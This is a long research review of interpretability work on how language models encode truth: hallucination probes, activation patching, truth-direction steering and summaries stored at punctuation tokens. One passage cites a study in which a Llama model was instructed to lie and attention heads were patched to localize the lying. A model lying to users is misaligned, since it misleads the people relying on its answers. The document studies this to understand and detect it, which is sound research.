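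The probe had evidently learned which option was right, and almost nothing about which option a given answer would end up choosing. Its training may have encouraged this, since about 88 percent of the answers with a readable option were correct. In another comparison among answers to the same question, a probe for correctness scored 0.655 and a classifier given only the words scored 0.611, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

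### What the answer adds

Orgad and colleagues ran a similar test with a probe at the exact answer and got a much better result. They sampled 30 replies to each question from Mistral-7b-Instruct and selected the one the probe scored highest. A probe at the end of the question could only have chosen at random. Selecting with the exact-answer probe improved accuracy on trivia, arithmetic and pronoun questions. When the model usually answered correctly, accuracy on trivia barely rose. When it was usually wrong but sometimes right, or split its replies between two answers, accuracy in some cases rose by 30 to 40 percentage points.

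The probe's choice was compared with the most common of the 30 answers. If the probe had only measured how probable an answer was, it would have tended to pick the most common one too, and couldn't have gained much where that answer was wrong. This comparison is the best evidence in the study that activations at the exact answer contain information about whether that answer is true.

Consistent errors are much harder for probes to detect than scattered answers. Using the same kind of sampling, Orgad and colleagues sorted trivia questions by the pattern of the model's answers and trained a probe to identify each pattern. Across the four models, the probe for questions with more than ten different answers scored 0.84 to 0.90, while the probe for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time scored 0.59 to 0.67.

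Probes trained on one dataset also transferred poorly to others. Most scored above 0.5, but Orgad and colleagues counted reversed rankings as successes. After they subtracted the score of a baseline that uses only the model's outputs, the probes showed little advantage except between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts. They conclude that models encode truth in several ways instead of one universal way. A simpler explanation may be that each probe combines truth with dataset-specific clues to difficulty. The results don't clearly distinguish between these explanations.

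### Information from the question and from the answer

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, argue that the information these probes read comes through two routes. In the question-anchored route, the probe's prediction depends on information flowing from the question to the answer. In the answer-anchored route, it depends on the generated answer alone. They tested 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four question datasets, with 2,000 training and 2,000 test examples from each.

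Their analysis starts from exact question tokens, the words that name the subject and the property asked about. In "What is the capital of South Carolina?", these are "South Carolina" and "capital". For each attention weight A from these tokens to later ones, they calculated a saliency score,

|A · ∂L/∂A|

where L is the probe's loss. A high score means that a small change in that weight would noticeably change the loss. On two datasets, the scores formed two clusters, one near zero and one much higher, which suggested two mechanisms.

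For a probe at layer k, they then zeroed the attention from every later position to the exact question tokens in layers 1 to k. If this changed the probe's classification of a reply, they labeled the reply question-anchored, and otherwise answer-anchored. The probe's probabilities shifted a lot in the question-anchored group and hardly at all in the answer-anchored group. Zeroing attention to randomly chosen question tokens had much smaller effects.

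In a second intervention, Luo and colleagues took correct replies and replaced the exact question tokens with those from another question. The probe's prediction changed far more often for question-anchored replies than for the others. Finally, they removed the question and ran the model on the reply alone. Predictions again shifted substantially for question-anchored replies and stayed nearly constant for the others.

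Question-anchored replies were more often correct and tended to concern better-known entities. A separate probe could predict a reply's group from its unaltered activations, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.93 across three models. Luo and colleagues used this to build two improved detectors. One trains a separate probe for each group and mixes their outputs according to the predicted group. The other strengthens or weakens attention from the answer to the question before probing. For Llama-3-8B, the AUROCs were:

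| Detector | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary probe | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Two ordinary probes, mixed | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| A probe for each group, mixed | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Adjusted attention | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The interventions show convincingly that many predictions depend on the question. The case for two mechanisms is weaker, because a single mechanism could produce the same groups. Suppose blocking the question lowers the probe's total, w · h + b, by 2 for every reply. A reply that starts at 1 drops to −1, so the probe's probability that it is correct falls from 0.73 to 0.27 and the verdict changes. A reply that starts at 5 drops to 3, and the probability only falls from 0.99 to 0.95. Sorting replies by whether the verdict changed then produces one group with large shifts in probability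 and one with tiny shifts, even though every total fell by the same amount.

The saliency scores have a similar problem. The derivative of the probe's loss with respect to its logit is p − y, the predicted probability minus the label. This is close to zero whenever the probe gives the correct label a probability near 1, however much its prediction depended on the question.

The link with accuracy could also have a simpler cause. If predictions usually shift towards "incorrect" without the question, the replies whose classification changes will mostly be those the probe had classified as correct. That alone would make them more accurate and more likely to concern familiar entities. A second probe could then predict which group a reply belongs to by recovering the first probe's prediction. Comparing replies with the same original score would test this. Limiting the replacement experiment to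 correct replies doesn't, since the probe may give those replies very different scores.

Answer-anchored predictions can't simply reflect whether the answer is true, unless the reply repeats enough of the question to be checked by itself. If another state replaces South Carolina in the question, "Columbia" becomes wrong, and a probe that tracked truth should give a different prediction. When the reply can't be checked by itself, the probe may be picking up wording that is typical of the model's mistakes.

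Luo and colleagues found the same split at the final token, the last exact answer token and the token just before the exact answer. At the token just before the exact answer, the model hasn't written the answer yet, so predictions that survive the blocking must rely on the opening words of the reply or on parts of the question that remained visible. "Answer-anchored" is therefore a misleading name for these predictions.

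### Unsupported names and dates in long text

A long reply can contain dozens of true and false claims, so a single label for the whole reply means little. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues labelled individual entities, such as names, dates and citations, in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). They asked models for detailed answers about subjects such as biography, science and law. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then marked each entity as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The probe's positive class combines the last two labels, so the probe is trained to find unsupported entities, not only false ones.

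These labels are fairly noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84 percent of the labels in a sample of 50. In a test, the labelling system caught 729 of 904 deliberately inserted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged entities.

An entity often spans several tokens, and only some of them may be wrong. In "born in 2002", the mistake may lie in the final digits alone. Obeso and colleagues handled this with a loss that, leaving out some weights, is

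(1 − ω) Σ (over tokens i) ℓ(y(i), p(i)) + ω Σ (over entities s) ℓ(y(s), max of p(i) within s)

Here ℓ is the logistic loss, y is the label and p is the probe's output. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. At first, the probe has to label every token. Later, it only needs one high-scoring token in each unsupported entity and low scores throughout each supported one.

On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. Adding small trainable adapters to the model's layers raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90, but the adapters change the activations, so only the 0.87 result shows what a probe can read from the original model.

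The probes also detected unsupported entities in text that other models had written. The model receives this text as input, as it does the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada," so the information at an entity can't depend entirely on the model having written it.

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, compared linear probes with small neural networks on the same kind of labels. The networks scored higher on long factual answers (0.95 against 0.90) and on trivia (0.92 against 0.83), but slightly lower on medical answers (0.955 against 0.965). Some of the information at these tokens may therefore not be linearly decodable. The figures need some caution because every probe's reported accuracy equals its AUROC to four decimal places, which is probably a mistake in the table.

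A probe with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms. Only 12 percent of the tokens that the linear probe flagged on trivia were unsupported, despite its AUROC of 0.83. The share of flags that are correct falls as unsupported tokens become rarer, even if the AUROC stays the same.

### The end of a claim and the end of a reply

None of this directly contradicts the finding that truth is readable at the full stop of a short statement. Obeso and colleagues' probes don't test that finding, because their training labels count every token outside an entity as negative, including the full stop after a false date. A low score there may reflect the training labels, even if the activation contains information about truth.

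Orgad and colleagues compare positions, but their probes predict whether the model's own answer is correct, rather than whether a given statement is true. A probe can reach a high AUROC on generated answers just by detecting how difficult the question is, which wouldn't help on Marks and Tegmark's paired city statements. The closest equivalent to those pairs would be one correct and one incorrect reply to the same question. A probe at the end of the question would score exactly 0.5, and any higher score later in the reply would have to come from what the model wrote. Repeating the comparison of positions on such pairs would show how much of the peak at the exact answer depends on the answer itself.

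The last generated token differs from the full stop in "The city of Chicago is in Canada." because it ends a whole reply and may come long after the relevant claim, with other claims in between. Averaging over the reply has a related drawback, since most of its tokens have little to do with the answer.

A fairer comparison uses the token right after the exact answer, which in "Hartford, an iconic city" is a comma. For both instruction-tuned models on trivia and arithmetic, the AUROC at this token was within 0.02 of the AUROC at the exact answer. If this token is often punctuation, these results support the idea that truth can still be decoded from the punctuation that ends a claim, although they don't show that the punctuation stores a summary. AUROC fell more on some tasks where the answer is a single label. For the base Mistral model, it fell from 0.95 to 0.85 on film reviews and from 0.84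 to 0.75 on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

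## Patching activations to find where the model's verdict is decided

A probe can't show whether the model uses the truth information at a position. Before training any probes, Marks and Tegmark patched activations in LLaMA-2 to find which positions affect the model's verdict.

### Swapping Chicago for Toronto

The few-shot prompt contains three statements, each followed by "This statement is:". The first two are worked examples, one placing Tokyo in Japan with the label TRUE and the other placing Hanoi in Poland with the label FALSE. The third is "The city of Chicago is in Canada." It has no label, so the prompt ends at the colon and the model's next token should be its verdict. A second prompt is identical except that "Toronto" replaces "Chicago", which makes the last statement true.

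The experiment then has four steps:

1. Run the model on the Toronto prompt and save the activation at every token position and layer.
2. Run the model on the Chicago prompt, but replace the activation at one position and one layer with the saved one. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
3. Record log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) for the next token.
4. Repeat for every other position and layer.

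LLaMA-2-13B has 40 layers. If each word and punctuation mark is one token, there are nine positions from the city's name to the final colon, so patching each position at each layer separately takes 360 runs.

The measure in step 3 is positive when the model gives TRUE a higher probability than FALSE. If the model gives TRUE a probability of 0.1 and FALSE a probability of 0.8, the measure is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1. If a patch changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.2, the measure rises to about 1.1.

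Some of the results are certain before anyone runs the experiment. The prompts differ only at the city's name, so replacing the starting vector of "Chicago" with that of "Toronto" turns the run into the Toronto run. The model computes its next token from the last position's activation after the final layer, so replacing that activation must also reproduce the Toronto answer. Positions before the city can have no effect, because their activations are the same in both runs. The experiment is needed to find the layer at which the difference spreads from the city's name to later positions, and which positions it passes through on its way to the colon.

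### Three groups of influential activations

In LLaMA-2-13B, the activations with large effects fell into three groups. The first, at the city's name, probably encodes which city it is. The second is at "Canada" and the full stop after it. The third is at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. When Marks and Tegmark applied the model's output layer directly to the activations in this third group, the top-scoring tokens were words like "true" and "TRUE", so this group already contains the verdict.

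They hypothesize that the middle group stores the statement's truth because it sits at the end of the statement, the first place where the model has processed the whole claim, and because changing it changes the verdict. The model could have worked without this group by comparing "Chicago" and "Canada" at the colon, where attention can reach both words directly.

The middle group covers both the final word and the full stop, so patching alone gives no reason to prefer either. Marks and Tegmark chose to probe the activation in this group that is computed last, which in LLaMA-2-13B is the one at the full stop in layer 15. Plots of the two positions gave them another reason to prefer the full stop.

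LLaMA-2-7B showed the same effect at the full stop. LLaMA-2-70B showed it for city statements but not for Spanish translations, and the paper doesn't explain why. For the translations, the difference between the true and the false version must still reach the end of the prompt, which could happen in at least three ways. The last position could get this information directly from the Spanish and English words. The model could gather it at some other token, such as the word "statement". Or it could be spread over several tokens, so that no single patch has much effect.

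Patching one position at a time would miss a signal spread across many positions. Suppose the colon adds up equal signals from ten earlier positions. Each patch then moves the total by only a tenth of the full difference, so the map looks almost empty even though the ten positions together determine the answer. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) argues that fact recall is spread out in a similar way. Its method allows one patch to cover all the tokens of a name. For LLaMA-2-70B, patching the last word, quotation mark and full stop of a translation together would be a better test than patching the full stop alone.

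### How facts leave the subject's name

The first and last groups fit earlier work on how models recall facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave models unfinished sentences about a subject, added noise to the subject's tokens, and restored the original activations one at a time. Restoring activations helped most in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name and in the late layers at the last token of the prompt. They proposed that MLP blocks at the last subject token retrieve what the model has stored about the subject.

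Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, blocked attention between chosen positions to trace how a fact about a subject reaches the last prompt token. In their account, early MLP blocks add many facts about the subject to the activation at the subject's last token. Information about the relation, such as "is in", moves to the last prompt token. Attention heads then extract the fact that fits the relation from the subject's position and move it to the last prompt token.

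For the Chicago sentence, this suggests that the activation at "Chicago" acquires a link to the United States in the early layers. Attention at "Canada" or the full stop could then retrieve that link for comparison with Canada. Both studies used unfinished sentences, where predicting the next word from the last prompt token requires the fact. In a verdict prompt, the claim ends several tokens before the answer, so the information could pass through an intermediate token first.

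The shift from the subject to the end of the prompt isn't specific to truth. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) patched OLMo-2-13B on a task in which the model reads "the linguist will see the student" and has to complete the passive version with "linguist". The most effective position to patch moved from the subject in early layers to the final token in late ones. This task doesn't require judging whether a statement is true, so the first and last groups in LLaMA-2 are weak evidence about truth, and the middle group is more informative.

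A model can also transfer information about a subject between tokens and still answer incorrectly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) patched subject tokens and blocked attention from them to the last token in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Information about the subject spread from the middle layers onward both when the model recalled a correct fact and when it gave a wrong answer that it associated with the subject. The effect was weaker for wrong answers with little connection to the subject. A large patching effect at "Chicago" may therefore show only that the model is using what it associates with Chicago, accurate or not.

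How important a position appears also depends on how the effect of patching is measured. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL in windows of five layers and scored the results both by the probability of the answer and by the difference between two tokens' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Compared with the logit difference, the probability score made the last subject token look more important relative to the subject's middle tokens.

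Marks and Tegmark measured the effect of patching with log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE). This equals the difference between the two tokens' logits, because the conversion to probabilities divides both tokens' values by the same total, which cancels in the subtraction. Their later steering experiment used P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) instead, so effect sizes from the two experiments are not directly comparable. For example, if TRUE and FALSE share all the probability, raising the logit difference from −2 to 0 raises the probability difference by 0.76, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 0.20.

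### What else the full stop could carry

The full stops in the Chicago and Toronto prompts differ in more than truth value, because one follows a sentence about an American city and the other follows one about a Canadian city. If attention copies "the city is in Canada" to the full stop, then at the colon the model could compare that with the word "Canada" and arrive at TRUE. Patching would then change the verdict even though the full stop held no truth value.

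Patching in activations from other statements could distinguish between these possibilities. The table shows the expected verdict after replacing the activation at the full stop in "The city of Chicago is in Canada."

| Statement that supplies the new full stop | If it carries a truth value | If it carries the city's country |
|---|---|---|
| "The city of Toronto is in Canada." | TRUE | TRUE |
| "The city of Paris is in France." | TRUE | FALSE |
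| "The city of Toronto is in France." | FALSE | TRUE |

The patching experiment corresponds to the first row, where both explanations give the same prediction. The other two rows would tell them apart.

The worked examples are a second complication. Because they come before the statement, the model can attend to them at the full stop and already prepare to say TRUE or FALSE there. It may not do this when it reads the same sentence in an encyclopedia. Even the second and third rows of the table wouldn't distinguish a truth value from a prepared answer. To tell them apart, a researcher could patch the full stop's activations into a prompt whose examples have reversed labels, with FALSE after the true statement and TRUE after the false one. The model should then output the reversed label if the full stop carries a truth value, and the word from the original prompt if it carries a prepared answer.

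### Steering at the end of the statement

Marks and Tegmark partly dealt with both problems in a second experiment. They added a single truth direction to the middle group instead of copying a whole activation from a matching sentence. They found each direction with probes trained on other datasets, whose statements had no worked examples and no request for a verdict. A direction found from statements about cities has no obvious way to convey what the Spanish word "carne" means, so if adding it changes the verdict on a translation, it probably conveys something more general.

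The test prompts had the same form as before, but used Spanish translations. Each prompt gave two labelled examples, then a new translation followed by "This statement is:". The researchers added the direction for false statements and subtracted it for true ones. They scaled the step so that, as measured by the probe, it would turn the average false statement in the training data into the average true one.

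They scored the results with the normalized indirect effect. Let PD⁺ and PD⁻ be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over true and false statements without any intervention, and let PD⁻* be the average over false statements after adding the direction. The effect from false to true is

(PD⁻* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

The formula for the reverse experiment swaps the plus and minus signs in the superscripts. Suppose that true statements average 0.80 and false ones −0.60, and that adding the direction raises the false ones to 0.59. The normalized indirect effect is then (0.59 + 0.60) / (0.80 + 0.60) = 0.85. This does not mean that 85 percent of the verdicts changed. The average in this example crosses from FALSE to TRUE at an effect of 0.43. The effect can exceed 1 when steered statements get more confident verdicts than genuine examples do.

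For LLaMA-2-13B, the effects on Spanish translations were:

| Training data for the direction | Difference in means, false to true | Difference in means, true to false | Logistic regression, false to true | Logistic regression, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
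| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The difference-in-means direction from city statements and their negations thus has nearly the full effect on translations. This is hard to explain if the end of the sentence encodes only which city or country is involved. Even the direction from "larger than" statements, which contain no places or translations, has an effect of 0.71 to 0.79.

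Logistic regression did much worse, perhaps partly because of the length of its step. Under Marks and Tegmark's scaling, the logistic regression step is the projection of the difference in means onto the logistic regression direction, so it can't be longer than the difference in means. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, where the two directions are 39 degrees apart, the logistic regression step has length 1.56 and the difference in means has length 2. At 75 degrees, the logistic regression step would be only about a quarter as long as the difference in means.

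Step length could also explain a result that Marks and Tegmark found surprising. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones made the probe more accurate on translations but cut the false-to-true effect from 0.71 to 0.26. In LLaMA-2-13B, the two kinds of comparison separate true from false in opposite directions, so averaging over both cancels most of the difference in means and leaves a short step. In LLaMA-2-70B, both kinds separate along a common direction, so little cancels, and the effect hardly changed (0.67 before and 0.66 after).

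Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, gave all their steps the same length, and logistic regression still had less effect than the difference in means, so length doesn't fully explain its weakness. They also used LLaMA-2-13B and copied Marks and Tegmark's intervention settings, but measured the effect on a later sentence.

Their prompts contained a premise, such as a statement that New York is in the northern hemisphere, followed by the word "correct", a full stop, and a hypothesis that the premise either implied or contradicted. They moved the activations at "correct" and at the full stop towards "false" and then probed the hypothesis. The probe assigned a lower probability to implied hypotheses and a higher probability to contradicted ones than it had before the change. This is evidence that information at the end of one sentence can affect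 how the model represents the next. But the largest change was about ten percentage points, and the experiment, like the token replacements of Luo and colleagues, measures a probe's output rather than the model's answer.

The settings that Schouten and colleagues copied are also a reason for caution about the size of the steering effects. With these settings, they added the direction at every layer from 8 to 14, each time in a step equal to the average difference between false and true statements. Each layer passes the residual stream on to the next, so unless later blocks remove the earlier additions, the activation will have moved by seven steps by the end of layer 14. Large effects from this intervention show that the model responds to the direction, but not that a difference of natural size would be enough to produce them.

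### The direction for likely text

The direction in the last row of the table complicates the claim that the middle group stores truth. Marks and Tegmark fitted it on their non-factual passages, and it is an unreliable truth probe. Yet adding and subtracting it in LLaMA-2-13B had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, respectively, on the model's verdicts. In LLaMA-2-70B the effects were 0.68 and 0.27.

They suggest the choice of test statements explains the result. In the Spanish translations, truth correlates at 0.95 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. If the model's verdict on a translation depends partly on how probable the text is, a direction for probable text will push that verdict towards TRUE. But they list this among the questions they couldn't answer.

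This explanation is less likely for the direction from cities and negated cities. Truth correlates positively with probability in the plain statements and negatively in the negated ones, so combining the two should remove much of probability's influence on the direction. In both models, this direction still had larger effects than the direction for likely text. So the end of the statement probably carries something closer to truth than to probability, but how much of the effect comes from each is unclear.

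Negated translations would make a better test, because truth and probability correlate at −0.89 in them. A direction that works through probability should lose its effect or push verdicts the wrong way, while a truth direction should still work. A random direction of the same length would also be a useful control, since a large enough push in any direction might disturb the verdict. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use a different control in their own steering test, subtracting the effect on random output tokens from the effect on correct ones.

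In LLaMA-2-70B, patching the full stop showed no effect on the Spanish translations, yet steering on the same dataset with the difference in means from cities and negated cities had effects of 0.81 and 0.95. One possibility is that the model stores truth information at the end of the translated statements but also elsewhere, so a single patch does little. Another is that the model doesn't normally store the information there but still uses it when researchers add it, because later attention heads read the truth direction from any position they can attend to.

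*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) found a similar mismatch in tasks unrelated to truth, using function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as giving antonyms when researchers add them to its activations. At the last prompt token, replacing the activation with the one from a matching prompt that shows the task correctly had almost no effect. A function vector scaled to the size of the natural difference also had little effect, although the usual, unscaled vector worked. Successful steering at a position therefore doesn't imply that the model normally relies on that position.

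### The search in newer models

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, compared token positions in Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model a statement and asked for "Yes" or "No". At each layer and each of the last five token positions, they used gradient descent to find a direction that would change the answer. Directions from the final position worked best. The effect was strongest 60 to 75 percent of the way through the layers, and a single direction changed nearly every answer.

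This result provides little evidence about the end of the statement. In the standard chat templates for both model families, five tokens follow the user's text, so the five positions may all come after the full stop. Yu and colleagues also applied each direction at every token position, regardless of which position it came from. The depth also differs, since layer 15 is less than 40 percent of the way through LLaMA-2-13B. The training objective rewarded any direction that produced the right word, so the method may have found directions for saying "Yes" or "No". That would make the result closer to the last of the three groups in LLaMA-2 than to the middle one.

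Several directions at right angles to one another also changed the model's answers. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, sets of five such directions still changed the answers almost every time. For Gemma-2-9B, the first direction in each set had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference in means, and the others had essentially zero similarity to it. A direction that changes verdicts therefore may not be the one the model normally uses.

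Du, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the LLaMA-2 experiment more closely in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. To find out whether the training that turns a base model into an assistant moves its factual knowledge, they patched both versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Their pairs also differed only in the subject, as in "The city of Seattle is in France." and "The city of Paris is in France." Four labelled examples preceded each statement. They averaged the results over many pairs, including 238 for cities, 406 for "larger than" and 25 for Spanish translations. The patching maps for LLaMA-2 appear to show one prompt each, so the averaging is a considerable improvement.

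The subject, the object and the last token were the influential positions in all the models and datasets. The base and assistant versions had almost identical maps, with correlations of 0.98 or higher in the Llama family. When Du and colleagues patched activations from the base model into the assistant version, it nearly always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed.

The effect at the object agrees with half of the middle group in LLaMA-2. Both sentences in a pair end in "France", so anything a patch changes at that position must have come from the city through attention. Du and colleagues interpret these positions as places where the model stores knowledge, but the activation at "France" could also contain the result of comparing the city with the country.

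They don't mention the full stop, perhaps because patching it had little effect, but their maps would not show even a moderate effect. They divided the range between the lowest and highest average score into twenty equal bins and set the lower ten to zero. If the scores ran from −4 to 4, a patch at the full stop that raised the score from −4 to −0.1 would appear to have done nothing. The effect at the final word recurs in newer models, but the evidence for an effect at the full stop remains much weaker. The unthresholded scores from the same experiment would show whether patching the full stop also has an effect.

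Experiments on other components also make small patching effects harder to interpret. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied true-or-false verdicts in four models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. They replaced the values of individual neurons with values from a version of the statement whose ending had been changed to reverse its truth. One neuron in the Llama model, and two in each of the others, accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the total effect on the verdict.

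Many later neurons oppose these main ones. When Ahmad and colleagues weakened the main neurons' signal, the opposition weakened in proportion, and beyond a certain point it turned into support. The later neurons therefore partly offset the change before it reaches the final answer. If the same happens when researchers patch a whole activation, a small effect at the full stop is only weak evidence that the position doesn't matter.

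*Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) provides indirect evidence about position. The researchers told a Llama model to lie about true-or-false questions, then patched 46 attention heads over the last part of the prompt. Accuracy dropped sharply when they shortened the patched stretch from 15 tokens to 10, and again from 5 to 1, but not from 10 to 5. So the heads seem to do relevant work in two separate places, one of them well before the answer. This resembles the middle and last groups in LLaMA-2, but the researchers counted positions from the end of the prompt and didn't match them to particular words.

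*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) patched activations at whole sentences and single full stops in logic problems with the answers "True", "False" and "Unknown". In all three models tested, patching the first sentence had a large effect in early layers and a much smaller one later. In GPT-2 and a DeepSeek model, the effect of patching only the first full stop peaked at about the layer where the sentence's effect fell. The study suggests that information moves from the sentence to its full stop. The timing across layers is consistent with this, but a sentence in a logic problem is a premise to be taken as true, so the information may be the content of the premise rather than a judgement about its truth.

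Models don't always use punctuation or line breaks in this way. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) patched models as they wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. To rhyme, a model has to carry forward the sound of the first line's last word, and the line break would be a convenient place to store it. In Llama-3 models of 3 billion parameters and more, patching the last word had peak effects of 0.85 to 0.91, while patching the line break had no clear effect at any size up to 70 billion. In Gemma-3, the line break began to matter only in the 27-billion-parameter model, with a peak of 0.63, and the comma just before it had almost no effect even there. Whether a token gathers information can thus depend on the model's family and size, and can differ between neighbouring tokens, so a result for the full stop in LLaMA-2 may not hold in other models.

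## Removing punctuation to test whether it stores a summary

The influence of the full stop in LLaMA-2 would make sense if the model stores information about a statement there and uses it later. This idea comes from research on sentiment, not truth. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that models store part of the information about whether a text is positive or negative at tokens with no sentiment of their own (commas, full stops and some nouns) and use it later. They named this the summarization motif.

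### From emotive words to a neutral token

The simplest case is GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, completing prompts like "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". Tigges and colleagues traced its choice between words like "great" and "terrible" to nine attention heads. Some of these heads copy sentiment from "incredible" and "enjoyed" to the last "movie", a neutral word. Later heads bring sentiment to the final "is", both from that "movie" and directly from those two words.

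Punctuation plays a larger part in Pythia-2.8b. Each prompt described how two people feel about parties, beginning with a phrase such as "John hates parties," then said that both had received an invitation to a gala, and ended with "John feels very". The model had to choose between "excited" and "nervous". Several important heads attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties" and less to the words before it. They passed the information to the second "John" and to "feels", where later heads read it.

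Tigges and colleagues compared the comma with the phrase by replacing the attention heads' values at those positions with values from a prompt expressing the opposite sentiment. They kept all the attention weights fixed, because the model might otherwise have attended less to the altered commas. Replacing both the phrases and their commas reduced the logit difference between the two answers by 75 percent. Replacing only the phrases reduced it by 38 percent and replacing only the commas reduced it by 37 percent, so about half of the effect passed through the commas.

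They then ended each statement of preference with a full stop and inserted irrelevant sentences after it, such as one about the colour of John's hat. The table shows the effect of replacing the full stops, divided by the effect of replacing the phrases before them.

| Irrelevant tokens after the full stop | Effect of full stops relative to phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
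| 22 | 1.15 |

Tigges and colleagues conclude that models rely more on summaries as the distance grows. But the ratio of the full stops' effect to the phrases' effect would also rise if only the phrases lost influence. For example, if the effect of the full stops stayed at 10 percent while that of the phrases fell from 34 to 9 percent, the ratio would rise from 0.29 to 1.11 without the model storing or reading any more information at the full stops.

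### What the 36 percent is a share of

The best-known figures from this study come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of one-sentence film reviews. Tigges and colleagues added "Review Sentiment:" to each review and kept those that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 percent. They then removed the sentiment direction from the activations. If u is a vector of length one along that direction, this replaces an activation a with

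a − (a · u) u

which leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. In a separate test, they replaced the whole activation at each comma with the average comma activation from the same layer.

| Intervention | Fall in logit difference | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentiment direction at every token | 71% | 38 points |
| Remove random directions at every token | under 1% | under 1 point |
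| Remove the sentiment direction at commas only | 18% | 18 points |
| Replace each comma with the average comma | 17% | 19 points |

According to the paper's abstract, removing the direction everywhere destroys 76 percent of above-chance accuracy, "nearly half of which (36%)" is due to the commas. Both percentages are shares of above-chance accuracy. Guessing would get half the reviews right, so the model starts 50 points above chance. It loses 38 of those points when the direction is removed everywhere, and the commas account for 18 of the 38, or 47 percent.

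That share depends on the measure. By logit difference, the commas account for only about a quarter (18/71). Accuracy changes only when the model's classification of a review flips between positive and negative, so a modest loss of signal can flip many borderline cases. The effects of removing the direction at different positions also don't have to add up to the effect of removing it everywhere. If removing it everywhere except at the commas lowered accuracy by 35 points, the commas would seem to add only 3. Tigges and colleagues don't report that experiment.

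Replacing the entire comma activation did about as much damage as removing only the sentiment direction from it. This suggests that most of what the commas contribute to the task lies along that direction. A useful control would be to average the activations at other neutral words, such as "the", and see whether that does less damage. The experiment did not change the full stops, so the 36 percent applies only to commas.

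### Necessity and sufficiency in logic problems

Chauhan and Geiger reported that a small GPT-2 model gathers information about facts and rules at full stops (*GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens*). Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues extended this to the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma (*Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, 2026; an earlier version appeared in 2025 as *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*).

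The models read problems such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" and answered true, false or unknown. Fine-tuning on the task raised their accuracy from 27 to 45 percent before training to 93 to 96 percent after it.

Chauhan and colleagues ran two tests at each layer. To test whether punctuation is necessary, they zeroed the activations at all full stops and the question mark. If accuracy collapses, the model depends on the activations at those positions. To test whether punctuation is sufficient, they kept only those activations and zeroed the rest. If accuracy stays high, the punctuation activations hold enough information for the answer. The table counts layers from zero.

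| Model | Layers where punctuation is sufficient | Layers where it is both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7 to 11 | five of 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | first and last | one of 24 (the first) |
| Gemma 2B | 12, 15 and 17 | none |

The GPT-2 result mostly concerns the question mark, so it is weaker evidence for summaries at full stops than it appears. When Chauhan and colleagues tested the two marks separately, the question mark alone was both necessary and sufficient in the same five layers, 7 to 11, and also in layer 4. The full stops alone were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4.

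In the example prompts, the question mark is the last token, so GPT-2 probably produces its answer there. If so, the result for the late layers is nearly guaranteed because, as with patching, deleting the last position's final activation must destroy the answer and keeping it must preserve it. The results for the five layers would then show that GPT-2 has largely worked out its answer by layer 7, not that it stores summaries of sentences at punctuation.

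Keeping only the full stops at layer 7 also left accuracy high. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that information moves from the full stops to the question mark at that layer. But the full stops come before the question, so they can't contain any information about it. Zeroing the question's activations leaves the model with no information about the question except its length. The high accuracy may mean that many answers are easy to guess from the premises, that the prompts had another full stop after the question, or that the experiment had a fault.

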